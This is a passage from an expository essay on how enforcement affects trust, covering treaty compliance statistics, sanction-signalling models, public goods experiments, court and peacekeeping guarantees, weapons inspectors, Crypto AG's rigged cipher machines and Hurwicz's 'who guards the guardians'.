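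Simmons and Hopkins also challenged the statistics. Von Stein's model included a variable marking the years after signature, which by definition identifies countries that have signed. Because it predicts signing perfectly, it makes this kind of model's estimates unreliable. When they reran the model without correcting for selection, the estimated effects in the first two years rose by only about four percentage points. Most of the gap between the two studies came from other choices, especially how each handled the passage of time.

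For their own estimate, they compared signatories with similar countries that had not signed. They matched between 42 and 47 of 66 signatories on past restrictions, income, use of IMF credit and other characteristics. These included membership of the world trade system and openness to foreign capital, as measures of political will. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 percentage points less likely than their matches to impose restrictions (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 43.1).

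That interval is wide, and matching can't account for unmeasured differences, which were von Stein's original concern. Still, the reply makes it hard to argue that the treaty had almost no effect. But even the higher estimate, 24 points, is only about half of the 50-point gap between the two groups, so selection could explain much of the gap. A government's decision to accept Article VIII was probably better evidence of its aims than its compliance afterwards.

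### When imposing a penalty is bad news

So far, enforcement has at worst left A's belief unchanged. But it can also lower people's trust if they think the enforcer knows something they don't. Van der Weele (2007), in *The Signalling Power of Sanctions in Collective Action Problems*, models a society of egoists and conditional cooperators, who are willing to cooperate if they expect others to. The government knows how many of each there are, but citizens know only their own type.

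In the model, a citizen gains 1 by cheating, before any penalty, whatever her partner does. An egoist therefore cooperates only if the penalty is at least 1. A conditional cooperator also gains 1 if both sides cooperate, so she cooperates if the penalty plus her estimate of the chance that her partner will cooperate is at least 1. With a penalty of 0.4, for example, she cooperates if she thinks that chance is at least 60%.

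Penalties are costly to impose, so the government uses the full penalty of 1 only when there are many egoists. Suppose that every share of conditional cooperators is equally likely, and that cooperation is worth two and a half times the cost of the full penalty. The government then imposes the full penalty if conditional cooperators make up less than 80% of society, and a penalty of about 0.1 otherwise.

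A conditional cooperator starts by thinking that a stranger has a 67% chance of being like her, since her own type is some evidence about everyone else's. The penalty changes her mind:

| Penalty the government chooses | Her estimate that a stranger is a conditional cooperator | Who cooperates |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet announced | 67% | — |
| Low (about 0.1) | 90% | Conditional cooperators |
| Full (1) | 53% | Everyone |

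The full penalty makes everyone comply but also makes conditional cooperators more suspicious of one another. Someone who looked only at compliance would miss this harm. It could appear in another area of life where the penalty is only 0.4, or if the government later reduced the full penalty to 0.4. In either case, a conditional cooperator would cooperate with a belief of 67% but not with one of 53%. Van der Weele suggests that governments may become addicted to sanctions in this way, because they need more control to make up for the trust they have lost.

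The effect can also fall on one group. If a government punishes unemployed people for not looking for work, they may search harder, but taxpayers may conclude that the unemployed are lazy and become less willing to support them.

These results depend on penalties having a downside. Without one, the government would use the full penalty in every society, and citizens could learn nothing from it. For the same reason, a rule that applies to everyone casts no suspicion on any particular person. A missile officer, for instance, has little reason to take the two-person rule as an insult, because it applies to every crew. Public explanations matter too. A government that punishes cheats while showing that most people comply might even reassure people who cooperate only when others do. The model covers only a single encounter and leaves out the possibility that people learn to trust one another by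 seeing enforcement work. Experiments have tested some of these effects more directly.

### Leaving minor choices free

A could enforce the agreement where betrayal would be disastrous and leave B free in smaller matters. This seems worthwhile under the earlier calculation. If the minor matter is a tenth the size of the later dealing, A loses 0.32 by leaving B free and gains information worth 0.6 on the same scale.

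But this assumes that untrustworthy actors still hold back only 30% of the time. B would gain only 0.2 more by cheating in the minor matter than by being honest, and it could gain 5 later if A came to trust it. B will therefore behave well unless it is impatient or expects A to keep its distance anyway. A risks little by testing B with a small temptation, but small temptations are also the easiest for a patient actor to resist.

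A must also decide how well minor conduct predicts major conduct. Suppose B's restraint raises A's estimate that B is trustworthy in minor matters to 75%. If actors who are trustworthy in minor matters have a 60% chance of being trustworthy in major ones, and actors who are not have a 40% chance, A's estimate for major matters rises only from 50% to 55%. If those chances were 75% and 25%, it would rise to 62.5%.

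Yoder gives reasons why a state's conduct in minor matters may be only weakly connected to its conduct in major ones. Two states can agree on some issues and disagree on others, and they may differ over which issues matter most. A weak state concentrates its few resources on its own priorities, so its restraint elsewhere may mean only that it still lacks the means to do more. Bad conduct in a minor matter can also mislead, as it did in the nineteenth-century American quarrels with Britain.

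Free choices reveal more when B doesn't know which option A would approve of. *Offsetting Uncertainty* models states that are unsure what the other side will regard as cooperative. In the model, these states have little incentive to feign cooperation, so they pursue their real goals. Such a test works best if A keeps its preferences private, which is difficult after years of negotiating a detailed agreement.

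Leaving an actor free on a larger matter gives it a stronger temptation. *Retrenchment as a Screening Mechanism* (Yoder 2019) models a declining state's withdrawal from a region. The withdrawal makes hostile rising states more likely to try to change the regional order, so continued cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. The declining state risks losing influence in that region, but if the rising state proves hostile, the declining state can still oppose it elsewhere.

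Yoder's 2013 dissertation, *The Uncertainty of Decline*, examines Britain's withdrawal from the Western Hemisphere around 1900, which preceded a lasting friendship with the United States, and the American withdrawal from Eastern Europe after the Second World War, which preceded the Cold War. Soviet leaders attributed their conduct in Eastern Europe to insecurity and temporary military needs, so even that evidence needed interpreting. The dissertation finds that these cases, and two concerning preventive opposition, largely support the theory, but that leaders were mostly unaware of how much they could learn by withdrawing. The cases are therefore weak evidence about deliberate tests. A rising state that knew its rival had withdrawn to watch it would have had more reason to behave well.

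## What do experiments show about enforcement and trust?

Historical cases rarely show how an actor would have behaved under different rules, because nobody assigns treaties or penalties at random. Experimenters can randomly assign a penalty to some groups of volunteers but not others, then compare how much people cooperate and how much they trust one another.

Many of these experiments use a public goods game. In a typical version, each of four players receives 10 points a round and can put any number of them into a joint account. The experimenter doubles the points in the account and divides them equally among the four. A player gets back only half of each point she contributes, so she earns most by contributing nothing. But if all four contribute everything, each ends the round with 20 points, compared with 10 if no one contributes.

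### Crediting the rules instead of the person

If someone cooperates under threat of a penalty, her partners may attribute her cooperation to the penalty and expect it to stop when the penalty is removed. According to the theory of lost signals, full enforcement does not change an observer's belief about her trustworthiness. These experiments test whether that belief falls.

In 2002, Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan tested how contracts affect trust. Binding contracts produced cooperation, but people attributed it to the contract instead of to their partner, which made trust less likely to develop. Non-binding contracts, such as verbal promises, were better for trust because a partner who kept one had evidently chosen to cooperate.

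Mulder and colleagues (2006), in *Undermining trust and cooperation*, developed a method they called "Removing the Sanction". Some people played under a penalty for not cooperating, which the experimenter then abolished, while others never faced it. In three experiments, people who had experienced the penalty trusted their fellow group members less than the others did. The penalty also reduced cooperation when trust was high to begin with.

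But other research finds that constraints can raise trust. Robbins (2016), in *When Social Constraints Increase Trust*, asked about 2,800 American online workers how far they would trust a hypothetical person. Half judged car mechanics and half judged members of a student project group. The descriptions varied at random. Some mentioned a binding contract, and some said that misconduct would bring a fine or a compulsory ethics class. Constraints increased trust among people who attributed the person's reliability to circumstances. They made little difference to people who attributed it to character, who were more trusting anyway.

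These findings are compatible because the researchers asked about different situations. Robbins asked about people still under the constraint, so a favourable answer may express assurance about their incentives rather than trust in their character. Mulder and her colleagues asked what people believed once the penalty had been removed. A customer may feel safer with a mechanic who faces fines and still not know what he would do without them. Robbins's scenarios were hypothetical, and he could not randomly assign participants to attribute behaviour to character or to circumstances.

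### After the penalty has gone

Chen, Pillutla and Yao (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Cooperation Inducing and Maintaining Mechanisms in Public Goods Dilemmas*, suspected that earlier experiments had understated the damage to cooperation. Mulder's participants were not told what others contributed, so they never saw anyone cheat despite the penalty.

Chen and her colleagues therefore showed players everyone's contributions after each round. They tested 160 students in Hong Kong. In some groups, the highest contributor received a bonus of 6 points. In others, anyone who contributed fewer than 5 points lost 6. After five rounds the experimenters removed the bonus or penalty, and the groups played five more.

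Their second experiment, with 128 students in the United States, presented the game as three weeks of work on a shared translation project. There were no sanctions in the first week. In the second week, some groups had a bonus for the highest contributor, some had a fine for the lowest, and some received an email from a supervisor appealing to their sense of duty to the group. The bonuses and fines ended before the third week.

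Mizuno and Shimizu (2023) then tried to reproduce the Hong Kong result with 200 students in Japan. They registered their prediction and analysis method beforehand, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. Players received 20 points a round, and anyone who contributed fewer than 10 lost 12. The penalty again lasted five rounds, followed by five without it.

The table gives average contributions as a share of what players could have contributed. It combines the bonus and penalty groups in the two experiments that had both.

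| Experiment | While sanctions applied | After their removal | Groups that never had sanctions, at the same late stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, Hong Kong | 56% | 39% | 53% |
| Chen and colleagues, United States | 60% | 31% | 30% |
| Mizuno and Shimizu, Japan | 71% | 38% | 29% |

Contributions dropped sharply in all three experiments once the sanctions ended, but Hong Kong was the only place where they fell below those of groups that had never had sanctions. In the American experiment, contributions in the sanctioned groups fell from 45% in the first week to 31% in the third. Sanctions probably had little to do with this decline, because contributions in the comparison groups fell by more, from 49% to 30%. Chen and her colleagues nevertheless took the decline as evidence that sanctions undermine people's natural inclination to cooperate.

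In Japan, the groups that had faced the penalty kept contributing more than the others, though the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.13). The 95% confidence interval runs from a harm of 0.09 standard deviations to a benefit of 0.78, so harm as large as that seen in Hong Kong is unlikely. An earlier registered experiment by the same researchers also found no lasting harm.

Mizuno and Shimizu suggest that the penalty may have taught players a norm of contributing, which offset any loss of trust. Consistent with this, players under the penalty contributed 14 points on average, although 10 were enough to avoid the fine. Alternatively, the comparison groups may have contributed too little for a further decline to show.

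The evidence about trust itself is a little more consistent. In the American experiment, players rated their trust in the others on a seven-point scale at the end of the second week. The average was 2.98 in groups with sanctions, 3.34 in groups with no intervention and 3.72 in groups given the moral appeal. Chen and her colleagues found a significant difference between the sanctioned groups and all the others combined. This comparison probably exaggerates the harm from sanctions, because the appeal may have raised trust in some of the other groups.

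The appeal also seemed to affect conduct for longer. Groups that received it still contributed 50% in the third week, while the comparison groups contributed 30%. With only eight groups of each kind, though, the evidence for this difference is weak (p < 0.10).

### Enforcement while it lasts

Control can also cause resentment while it is still in force. In *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006), the economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld let one player decide how much to transfer to another, who could first impose a minimum. Many people gave less when the other player set a minimum than when he left the choice to them.

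Whether control raises the average transfer depends on how much the generous players reduce theirs in response. Suppose half the players would freely give 40 and the other half nothing, for an average of 20. A minimum of 10 makes the selfish half give 10. The average then rises to 22.5 if the generous half cut their transfers to 35, but falls to 17.5 if they cut them to 25.

In Falk and Kosfeld's experiment, control reduced people's voluntary effort enough to undermine its benefit. Four later repetitions with 476 subjects largely confirmed this loss of effort, but it was usually too small to cancel the benefit. The loss significantly outweighed the benefit only in an extension with 228 subjects who received a flat fee whatever they chose. When no money is at stake, people can easily say they would be generous if trusted and resentful if controlled. Surveys about imaginary workplaces may therefore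 exaggerate how much control backfires.

*Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation*, by Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, combines 187 results from 76 papers. On average, rewards raised cooperation by 0.51 standard deviations and punishments by 0.70, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If cooperation follows a bell curve, an effect of 0.70 means that the average person facing punishment cooperates more than about 76% of people who face none do. A fifth of the results were unpublished, which makes it less likely that journals' preference for positive findings produced the effect.

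This is good evidence that sanctions work while they apply. It is weaker evidence about what people do after sanctions end, and it excludes trust games, which most closely resemble relying on a single partner.

Sanctions had a larger effect when the people imposing them had to pay to do so. Balliet and his colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that someone who pays to punish cheats appears to care about the group. In van der Weele's model, people took a heavy penalty as a sign that society contained many egoists. But if fellow members pay to impose the penalty, people might take it as a sign that those members care about the group.

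### When there is another way to cheat

Most of these experiments give people only one way to cheat, and the penalty covers it. Mulder, van Dijk and colleagues (2006), in *When sanctions fail to increase cooperation in social dilemmas*, gave some participants another way to cheat. The sanction increased cooperation only when this alternative was missing. When it was available, some people switched to it, especially if they did not expect others to cooperate. In that case the sanction left the group worse off than no sanction.

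A penalty can do net harm if it pushes some offenders into a worse offence. Suppose that dumping waste in a river does the neighbours 5 units of harm and burning it at night does them 8. A fine for dumping persuades some offenders to dispose of their waste properly, while the rest start burning it. If 60% switch to proper disposal, the average harm per offender falls from 5 units to 3.2, but if only 20% do, it rises to 6.4. The fine reduces harm only if more than three-eighths of the offenders switch to proper disposal.

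The compliance condition must therefore hold for every way the actor might think of to break an agreement. Where it doesn't, trust still affects the result, because people who expect others to cooperate are less likely to look for a way around the rule.

### Why a mediocre court can be worse than a bad one

For a fixed set of actors, better enforcement makes betrayal less attractive. But Bohnet, Frey and Huck (2000) argue in *More Order with Less Law* that when enforcement improves from weak to medium, people may keep their contracts less often over time, because the improvement changes whom others are willing to deal with.

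Their model is a trust game with a court. A decides whether to enter a contract, and B decides whether to perform it. If B breaks the contract, the court holds B liable with probability q. B must then compensate A in full and pay the costs of the trial. With the numbers used here, the payoffs are:

| What happens | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
| A does not enter | 0 | 0 |
| B performs | 1 | 1 |
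| B breaks the contract and the court holds B liable | 1 | 0.5 |
| B breaks the contract and escapes | −1 | 2.5 |

A self-interested B gets an average of 0.5q + 2.5(1 − q) by breaking the contract, which exceeds the 1 from performing it whenever q is below 75%. Even if A knows that B will break the contract, A can expect q − (1 − q), which is positive once q exceeds 50%. Between 50% and 75%, A therefore enters contracts with people it knows will break them, and the court works like the insurance in the original trust game.

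| Chance that the court enforces | What happens to a self-interested B | Self-interested B earns | Honest B earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | A recognises the danger and refuses to deal | 0 | 1 |
| 60% | A enters, and B breaks the contract | 1.3 | 1 |
| 80% | A enters, and B performs | 1 | 1 |

Bohnet and her colleagues assume that a preference spreads when people who hold it earn more. Under a weak court, A has to choose partners carefully, so honest people get the contracts and honesty spreads. Under a mediocre court, A stops being careful, dishonest people earn more, and honesty dies out. Under a strong court, everyone honors the contract, so honesty makes no difference to earnings.

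The weak court helps only if A can at least roughly tell honest partners from dishonest ones. Otherwise A might refuse to deal with anyone. Some lenders do seem able to tell the difference. Bohnet and colleagues point to microfinance institutions such as Grameen Bank, which lend to poor borrowers without collateral, based largely on character.

They also apply the idea to corruption. American law allowed imprisonment and a fine of up to three times the bribe for an official who took one. The maximum fine deters a self-interested official only if the chance of paying it is at least one-third, and the legal scholar Susan Rose-Ackerman judged the real chance of being caught to be well below that. One cannot tell from the model whether the chance is low enough to make voters choose honest candidates more carefully.

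A laboratory experiment supported the predicted pattern of honesty spreading and dying out. It is better evidence about people's behavior than about their lasting aims, since people in a short experiment may learn which behavior is rewarded without changing those aims.

### When better enforcement makes trust matter more

In *The Complementarity between Trust and Contract Enforcement*, Bartling, Fehr and colleagues (2025) varied trust and enforcement separately to test whether people need trust less as enforcement improves. Their 629 subjects, mainly students in Zurich, traded in 37 markets.

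Each market had seven employers and ten workers and usually lasted fifteen rounds. An employer offered a wage between 1 and 100 and asked for a level of effort between 1 and 9. A worker who accepted could choose any level. More effort reduced the worker's earnings by up to 15 points, but it raised the chance that the employer would receive 100 points instead of 10. The highest effort produced an expected joint gain of 71 points and the lowest 14. Employers saw the result of the work but not the effort behind it, so they could not be sure whether a poor result came from low effort or bad luck.

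The experiment had three main strengths of enforcement:

- Under weak enforcement, employers could pay less than they had promised. Everyone's identity number changed each round, so nobody could recognise a former partner.
- Under medium enforcement, employers had to pay the wage they offered, but identity numbers still changed.
- Under strong enforcement, employers had to pay the wage, and identity numbers stayed the same. An employer could rehire workers who had produced good results and avoid the rest.

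None of these arrangements forced workers to make an effort. Better enforcement first bound the employers and then let them use what they had learned about each worker.

The researchers varied trust by showing employers, but not workers, a real example from an earlier experiment. Employers in the high-trust markets saw an example from a session in which well-paid workers had worked hard, while those in the low-trust markets saw one from a session in which workers had made little effort whatever they earned. Employers' answers to questions before the first round confirmed that the examples had changed their expectations.

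| Enforcement | Average wage paid, high trust | Average wage paid, low trust | Average effort, high trust | Average effort, low trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 11.6 | 8.5 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Medium | 33.9 | 16.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 |
| Strong | 43.3 | 17.7 | 5.5 | 3.3 |

Trust made almost no difference to effort when enforcement was weak. Employers promised generous wages but kept their promises in only about one deal in eight. Workers soon stopped believing them, including workers who would have worked hard in return for a good wage.

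Once employers had to pay what they offered, some workers responded to high wages with more effort, while others took the money and did as little as possible. On average, employers lost money by paying high wages, so the trusting ones gradually cut them, and effort fell too. By the last round, the difference in effort between high-trust and low-trust markets was no longer statistically significant.

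Under strong enforcement, the difference between trusting and distrustful employers lasted. Trusting employers paid a new worker 41 on average, saw the result, and paid about 50 when they sought out the same worker again. A poor result made them 28 percentage points less likely to renew their offer. This screening worked well, since workers chose an effort of at least 6 in 88% of cases when these employers paid more than 50. Distrustful employers paid new workers only 13. Nearly everyone makes little effort for a low wage, so these employers saw nothing to correct their pessimism.

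### Why the first test depends on trust

A simplified calculation with the experiment's payoffs shows why trust and enforcement can reinforce each other. Suppose an employer can pay any worker 10 and get an effort of 2, for an expected profit of 18. If it pays 50 instead, a worker who repays generosity chooses an effort of 8, for an expected profit of 32, while a selfish worker chooses 1, for a loss of 31.

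If the employer will never recognise the worker again, the high wage is worthwhile only if at least 78% of workers reciprocate generosity. An employer who thinks the share is 50% and one who thinks it is 10% will both pay 10, so their different levels of trust don't affect the wage.

If the employer can rehire the worker, and one round reveals which kind he is, a high wage also serves as a test. The employer who thinks the share is 50% expects a profit of 0.5 from the first high wage, which is 17.5 less than from the low wage. In each later round, he has an even chance of having found a worker who brings 14 more than the low wage does, an average gain of 7, so the test pays for itself after three further rounds. For the employer who thinks the share is 10%, the test costs 42.7 and brings an average gain of only 1.4 in each later round. It would take 31 rounds to pay for itself, twice as long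 as the experiment lasted.

Being able to recognise workers therefore helps only an employer with enough trust to try the high wage. Bartling and his colleagues give a similar explanation. In their model, a market with strong enforcement can settle into either screening and high wages or low wages and little effort from all workers, depending on employers' initial trust. They built the model after seeing the results, so it still needs an independent test.

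Some of the workers who passed the screening were not trustworthy. Effort in the high-trust markets fell in the last five rounds, when there was little future business to protect. In two extra markets that lasted 25 rounds, effort stayed high for about ten rounds longer, then fell as the end approached. These workers behaved like the patient, ill-meaning actors discussed earlier, although employers profited from them until their effort fell.

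The contrast between weak and medium enforcement is clear. The evidence that trust raises effort more under strong than under medium enforcement is weaker, because the difference is statistically significant only if the analysis leaves out the final rounds of the markets with strong enforcement. Each combination of trust and enforcement had just five markets. The high-trust employers expected roughly what the workers expected, whereas the low-trust employers were unusually pessimistic. The experiment is therefore better evidence of the harm pessimism can do than of the value of exceptional trust.

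### Enforcement strong enough to replace trust

In a fourth arrangement, Bartling and his colleagues let every employer see the results of every worker in the market, so a worker who cheated one employer risked losing offers from the other six. The researchers tested this only with distrustful employers. Workers' effort rose to about the level that trusting employers had achieved under strong enforcement.

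Trust can matter more as enforcement improves, then less once enforcement is good enough. At some levels of partial enforcement, dealing with others is profitable only for people who are willing to take a risk on them first.

The comparison is weaker because the researchers ran the fourth arrangement in 2023 and the others in 2011 and 2012. They could not randomly assign subjects between the fourth arrangement and the earlier ones, and Zurich students may have changed in the meantime. No trusting employers took part in the fourth arrangement, so we don't know whether trust would have raised effort even further.

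Bartling and his colleagues conclude that better courts may do little in an economy where people expect to be cheated, and that campaigns to encourage trust may do little where courts are weak. They recommend improving both together. The fourth arrangement suggests that making past conduct visible to everyone could be an alternative where trust is hard to build.

### From students to firms and states

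Experiments with students are useful for showing that an effect can occur and what causes it. Random assignment avoids the selection problem over which von Stein disagreed with Simmons and Hopkins. The results also show that enforcement doesn't always leave people less cooperative than before, and doesn't always make trust less important.

These experiments are a poor guide to the size of these effects elsewhere. The Zurich subjects earned about 48 Swiss francs for two and a half hours, and the American students in Chen's second experiment earned about $6. An hour or two of sanctions may be too short for habits, norms or resentment to develop. The experimenter collects every penalty, has no stake in the result, and announces clearly when the rule has ended. Real enforcers may be lazy or biased, and their rules often weaken gradually without any announcement.

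The results probably apply best to firms that hire, buy and lend repeatedly. Bartling and his colleagues compare their weak and medium arrangements to the informal sector in developing countries, where written contracts are rare and lenders often have no credit register. A firm there can try a new supplier with a small order and go elsewhere if the goods are bad. But a firm's owners, managers and staff have different interests, and none of these experiments included such organisations.

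Relations between rival states are much less like the experiment. The employers in Zurich had three more workers than they needed and could replace anyone who disappointed them, whereas a state can't choose another neighbour. An employer who hired a bad worker lost a few points and played another round a few minutes later. A government that tests a rival by disarming first may lose territory, and may wait years for the result. By then the rival may have a new leader, and the government will have learned very little about that person from the test.

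## Who has to be trusted once a mechanism is in place?

A state that is afraid to test its rival's good faith can ask for guarantees instead, but it then depends on whoever provides them. In the trust game, A needs to be 62.5% sure that an unrestrained B is trustworthy. Suppose B is purely self-interested, a third party, C, promises to punish any betrayal heavily, and B can find out beforehand whether C will keep that promise. B will be honest if C is reliable and betray A if not. A therefore has to be 62.5% sure that C is reliable, the same level of confidence it lacked in B.

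A is better off if B is as unsure as A about what C will do. If C imposes a penalty of 8 only a quarter of the time, B still loses an average of 2 per betrayal, as much as B gains, so even an unreliable enforcer can deter B. But B has a strong incentive to find out what C will do, or to pay C to do nothing. Moving trust from B to C helps most when C is easier to judge or bind than B.

### Enforcers who must be willing to act

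To make peace, the sides in a civil war have to merge or disband their armies, while states at war with each other can keep theirs. Each side in a civil war then risks destruction if the other attacks. Walter (1997), in *The Critical Barrier to Civil War Settlement*, argues that this danger, rather than hatred or incompatible demands, explains why negotiation ended only 20% of civil wars between 1940 and 1990 but 55% of wars between states.

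An outside power can protect both sides while they disarm. Walter examined 41 civil wars and called a settlement successful if it ended the fighting for at least five years.

| | Wars | Successful settlement | Decisive victory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiations and an outside guarantee | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Negotiations without a guarantee | 11 | 2 | 9 |
| No serious negotiations | 24 | 0 | 24 |

The first two rows make the fairer comparison, because a guarantee could not have helped where no talks took place. If guarantees had no effect and six of the 17 negotiated wars had received them at random, the chance that all six would be among the eight successes would be about 0.2%. The two successes without a guarantee were Colombia in 1958 and Yemen in 1970, where the parties had no organised armies of their own to disband.

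Luck is therefore a poor explanation. A better one is selection, since outside powers may offer guarantees mainly where they expect peace to hold anyway. Walter replies with the case of Uganda, where the government and the rebels agreed in December 1985 on how to share power and build a joint army. Britain and Canada declined to join the proposed peacekeeping force, and the agreement was never carried out. The case shows that settling the political terms was not enough, but Britain and Canada may have stayed away because they expected the agreement to fail. Dwyer (2017) noted in *Window for Peace* that there was still no systematic study of how such guarantees come about.

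Walter's way of counting guarantees also makes them look more reliable than they were. In 1979 three African states promised a neutral force to police a ceasefire in Chad. It did not arrive on schedule, and the new government collapsed within months. Walter's table lists Chad as a war without a guarantee, but lists Sudan as a war with one, although its southern rebels had little more than a personal promise of safety from the Ethiopian emperor, Haile Selassie. If Chad counted as a broken guarantee, the success rate would be six out of seven, which is still high. But combatants have to decide whether to disarm before they know whether the promise they received will be kept.

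The choice of which wars to include matters too. Walter counts Lebanon's 1976 agreement as a success, yet most historians date the end of the Lebanese civil war to 1990. *Designing Transitions from Violent Civil War* (Walter 1997) uses a stricter list, which leaves out both Lebanese cases and adds the 1992 settlements in El Salvador and Mozambique. Of its 29 wars, 17 led to serious negotiations and 13 to a signed settlement, and eight of those settlements lasted. Walter's later book, *Committing to Peace*, says that talks with outside help "almost always" succeeded, where the article had said "always". The book also gives more weight to power-sharing, and concludes that combatants need guaranteed positions in the new government as well as protection while they disarm.

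A guarantor may not need much force. *Liberal Social Reconstruction and the Resolution of Civil Wars in Central America* questions whether forceful guarantees are necessary at all. Walter's own account of Nicaragua supports this doubt. The guarantee there consisted of 260 unarmed UN peacekeepers and 800 Venezuelan paratroopers, who could hardly have stopped a determined army. She found that weak guarantees tended to accompany detailed power-sharing. In Sudan, for instance, the army's southern command was to be half northerners and half southerners, so each side kept some ability to protect itself.

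Later research has mostly confirmed that outside forces help. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed many statistical studies and found a strong link between peacekeepers and peace, though they also describe the limits of this research. The earlier work of one of the three had helped start this field of research.

Combatants still have to judge the guarantor. Walter thinks they will believe its promise only if it has its own reasons to keep it, enough force to punish either side, and some visible commitment, such as troops already in place. Robert Mugabe, a rebel leader in Rhodesia (now Zimbabwe), called the Commonwealth soldiers stationed with his fighters in 1979 "the really vital element" of the settlement there.

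A guarantor with a stake in the country is more likely to act, but also more likely to serve its own interests. The UN had no such stake in Rwanda, where it sent about 2,500 peacekeepers to support the 1993 peace agreement. When the genocide began in April 1994, Rwandan soldiers killed ten Belgian peacekeepers, Belgium withdrew its contingent, and the Security Council voted to cut the force to about 270. Syria had strong interests in Lebanon and sent 30,000 troops there in 1976, but it kept troops in the country until 2005 and used them to dominate Lebanese politics.

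### Inspectors who must neither lie nor spy

An enforcer needs to know when to act, so both sides must also trust whoever reports violations. A verifier can fail by missing cheating or hiding it. It can also fail by accusing the innocent, which weakens deterrence just as much. If B faces a penalty with probability q when it cheats and f when it complies, the penalty deters it only if

(q − f) × L ≥ G

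Suppose the penalty L is 8 and the gain G from cheating is 2. An inspector who reports a violation 80% of the time when B cheats and 60% when B complies looks strict but does not deter B, because cheating raises B's expected penalty by only (0.8 − 0.6) × 8 = 1.6, which is less than the gain of 2.

In the 1990s Iraq had reason to doubt that meeting its obligations on weapons would end the sanctions against it. In 1997 the American secretary of state, Madeleine Albright, said the United States did not agree that sanctions should end if Iraq met those obligations. Even an honest inspector's report of compliance might then have brought Iraq no relief.

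The inspectors also had divided loyalties. They worked for UNSCOM, a special commission the Security Council created in 1991. UNSCOM had no intelligence service, so it borrowed experts from governments that kept paying them, and it used photographs taken by American U-2 aircraft. When Iraq hid documents and equipment, UNSCOM began to intercept the radio traffic of the units it suspected.

In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used this eavesdropping for its own purposes. Scott Ritter, an American inspector who had resigned the previous August, made similar accusations. American officials said they had been helping the inspectors, and UNSCOM's chairman, Richard Butler, denied letting any country use the commission for spying. His predecessor, Rolf Ekéus, said in 2002 that the United States and other governments had pressed inspectors for information outside their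 task, including Saddam Hussein's movements.

All of these people had reputations to protect, so their accounts deserve some caution. But the dispute does not depend only on their honesty. The same Iraqi office hid the weapons programmes and guarded Saddam, so a recording of its radio traffic could help an inspector find documents and a pilot find Saddam. In December 1998, just after the inspectors left, American and British aircraft attacked targets including Iraqi security service buildings. Iraq did not let inspectors back in for almost four years.

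The Security Council replaced UNSCOM in 1999 with a new body whose inspectors worked for the UN instead of for their governments. Its head, Hans Blix, wanted intelligence to flow only one way, from governments to inspectors. This reduced the opportunity for spying, but governments have less reason to share what they know if they receive nothing in return.

Inspectors who report honestly also have to convince the enforcer. On 7 March 2003 the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency told the Security Council that inspectors had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded less than two weeks later. The agency was right, but American leaders trusted their own intelligence services more.

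### Manufacturers who must not keep a key

A government may buy a cipher machine so that it doesn't have to trust anyone who carries or overhears its messages, but it then has to trust whoever made the machine.

Crypto AG, a firm in neutral Switzerland, supplied cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In February 2020 the *Washington Post* and the broadcasters ZDF and SRF reported, using internal histories by American and German intelligence officials, that the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service had secretly bought the firm in 1970. Many of its machines used deliberately weakened ciphers, so its owners could read the buyers' messages. The Germans sold their share in the early 1990s, and the CIA kept the firm until 2018.

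Judging the honesty of the firm's staff would not have protected its customers. Iran arrested one of the firm's salesmen, Hans Bühler, in 1992 and held him for nine months. Bühler believed in his product and did not know who owned the company, so even interrogators who could read his mind would have found him honest.

Publishing the designs would have helped, although a published design shows only what the manufacturer claims to build. The weakness was in the cipher itself, so independent mathematicians could have studied it, as some of the firm's own engineers did. In 1977 the company fired one of those engineers after he fixed the weakness in machines used by Syria.

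To check that machines match their design, buyers can take some apart. They must choose these at random, or the manufacturer will supply good ones. Suppose a government buys 1,000 machines and dismantles 100. If 100 of the 1,000 are rigged, it is almost certain to find at least one. If only five are rigged, its chance is about 41%. Random sampling is therefore a weak defence against a spy who needs only one rigged machine, such as the one in the foreign minister's office. It works better against someone trying to evade a limit on AI training, who would need thousands of rigged chips.

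Crypto AG's machines were weak even when they matched their blueprints, so sampling them would not have exposed the firm unless the design had been published. Rival auditors might have exposed it, because the firm sold secure versions to some governments and weakened ones to others, and two customers who compared their machines could have noticed a difference.

However, an auditor who finds a weakness may prefer to use it rather than report it. A Swiss parliamentary inquiry reported in November 2020 that Swiss intelligence had known since 1993 that foreign services were behind Crypto AG, and had later benefited from the weakness in its machines. Swiss intelligence did not warn the company's customers. Rival audits work best against a flaw that only the other side could exploit. If American engineers found a flaw that would let either side cheat on a treaty, they might keep it secret for their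 own government to use.

The proposed treaty devices for AI chips would have public designs and monitored factories, which would make another Crypto AG less likely. Petrie and colleagues also propose keeping the circuit that responds to tampering separate from the processor that checks compliance, so that nobody could trigger it remotely. This would protect owners from one kind of hidden switch. Ansari points out that a single checking processor is easier to shield than thousands of small circuits spread across a chip, but is also a single point of failure.

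Even a perfect design would need monitoring after delivery, because researchers with physical access to chips have repeatedly defeated their built-in security features. A seal can reveal tampering, but it deters tampering only if an inspector checks it and reports honestly.

### Who guards the guardians?

If every inspector needs another inspector, the chain never ends. Hurwicz's Nobel lecture in economics, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?* (2007), takes this problem from the Roman poet Juvenal, who mocked setting guards over a wife because the guards would need guarding too. Plato had earlier thought it absurd that a guardian should need a guard.

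Hurwicz disagrees with economists who say that an equilibrium enforces itself because no player can gain by changing strategy alone. Their argument considers only the moves that the rules allow, and a player who cannot gain by any legal move might still gain by bribing the referee. He therefore analyses what he calls the true game, which includes the illegal moves. Enforcement succeeds if the illegal moves are less attractive than the legal ones. In the trust game, a penalty of 4 imposed half the time deters a self-interested B only if paying C to look away is not cheaper.

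Hurwicz describes several ways to end the chain. Some physical obstacles need no guard, such as the spikes that slash the tyres of drivers who leave a car park by the wrong exit. Some officials, whom he calls intervenors, obey the rules out of conviction and have the power to make others obey. Voters can act as the highest guardians by removing officials who tolerate corruption below them.

He also imagines three guards in a circle. The first watches a treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. No fourth guard is needed, provided that being watched keeps a guard honest.

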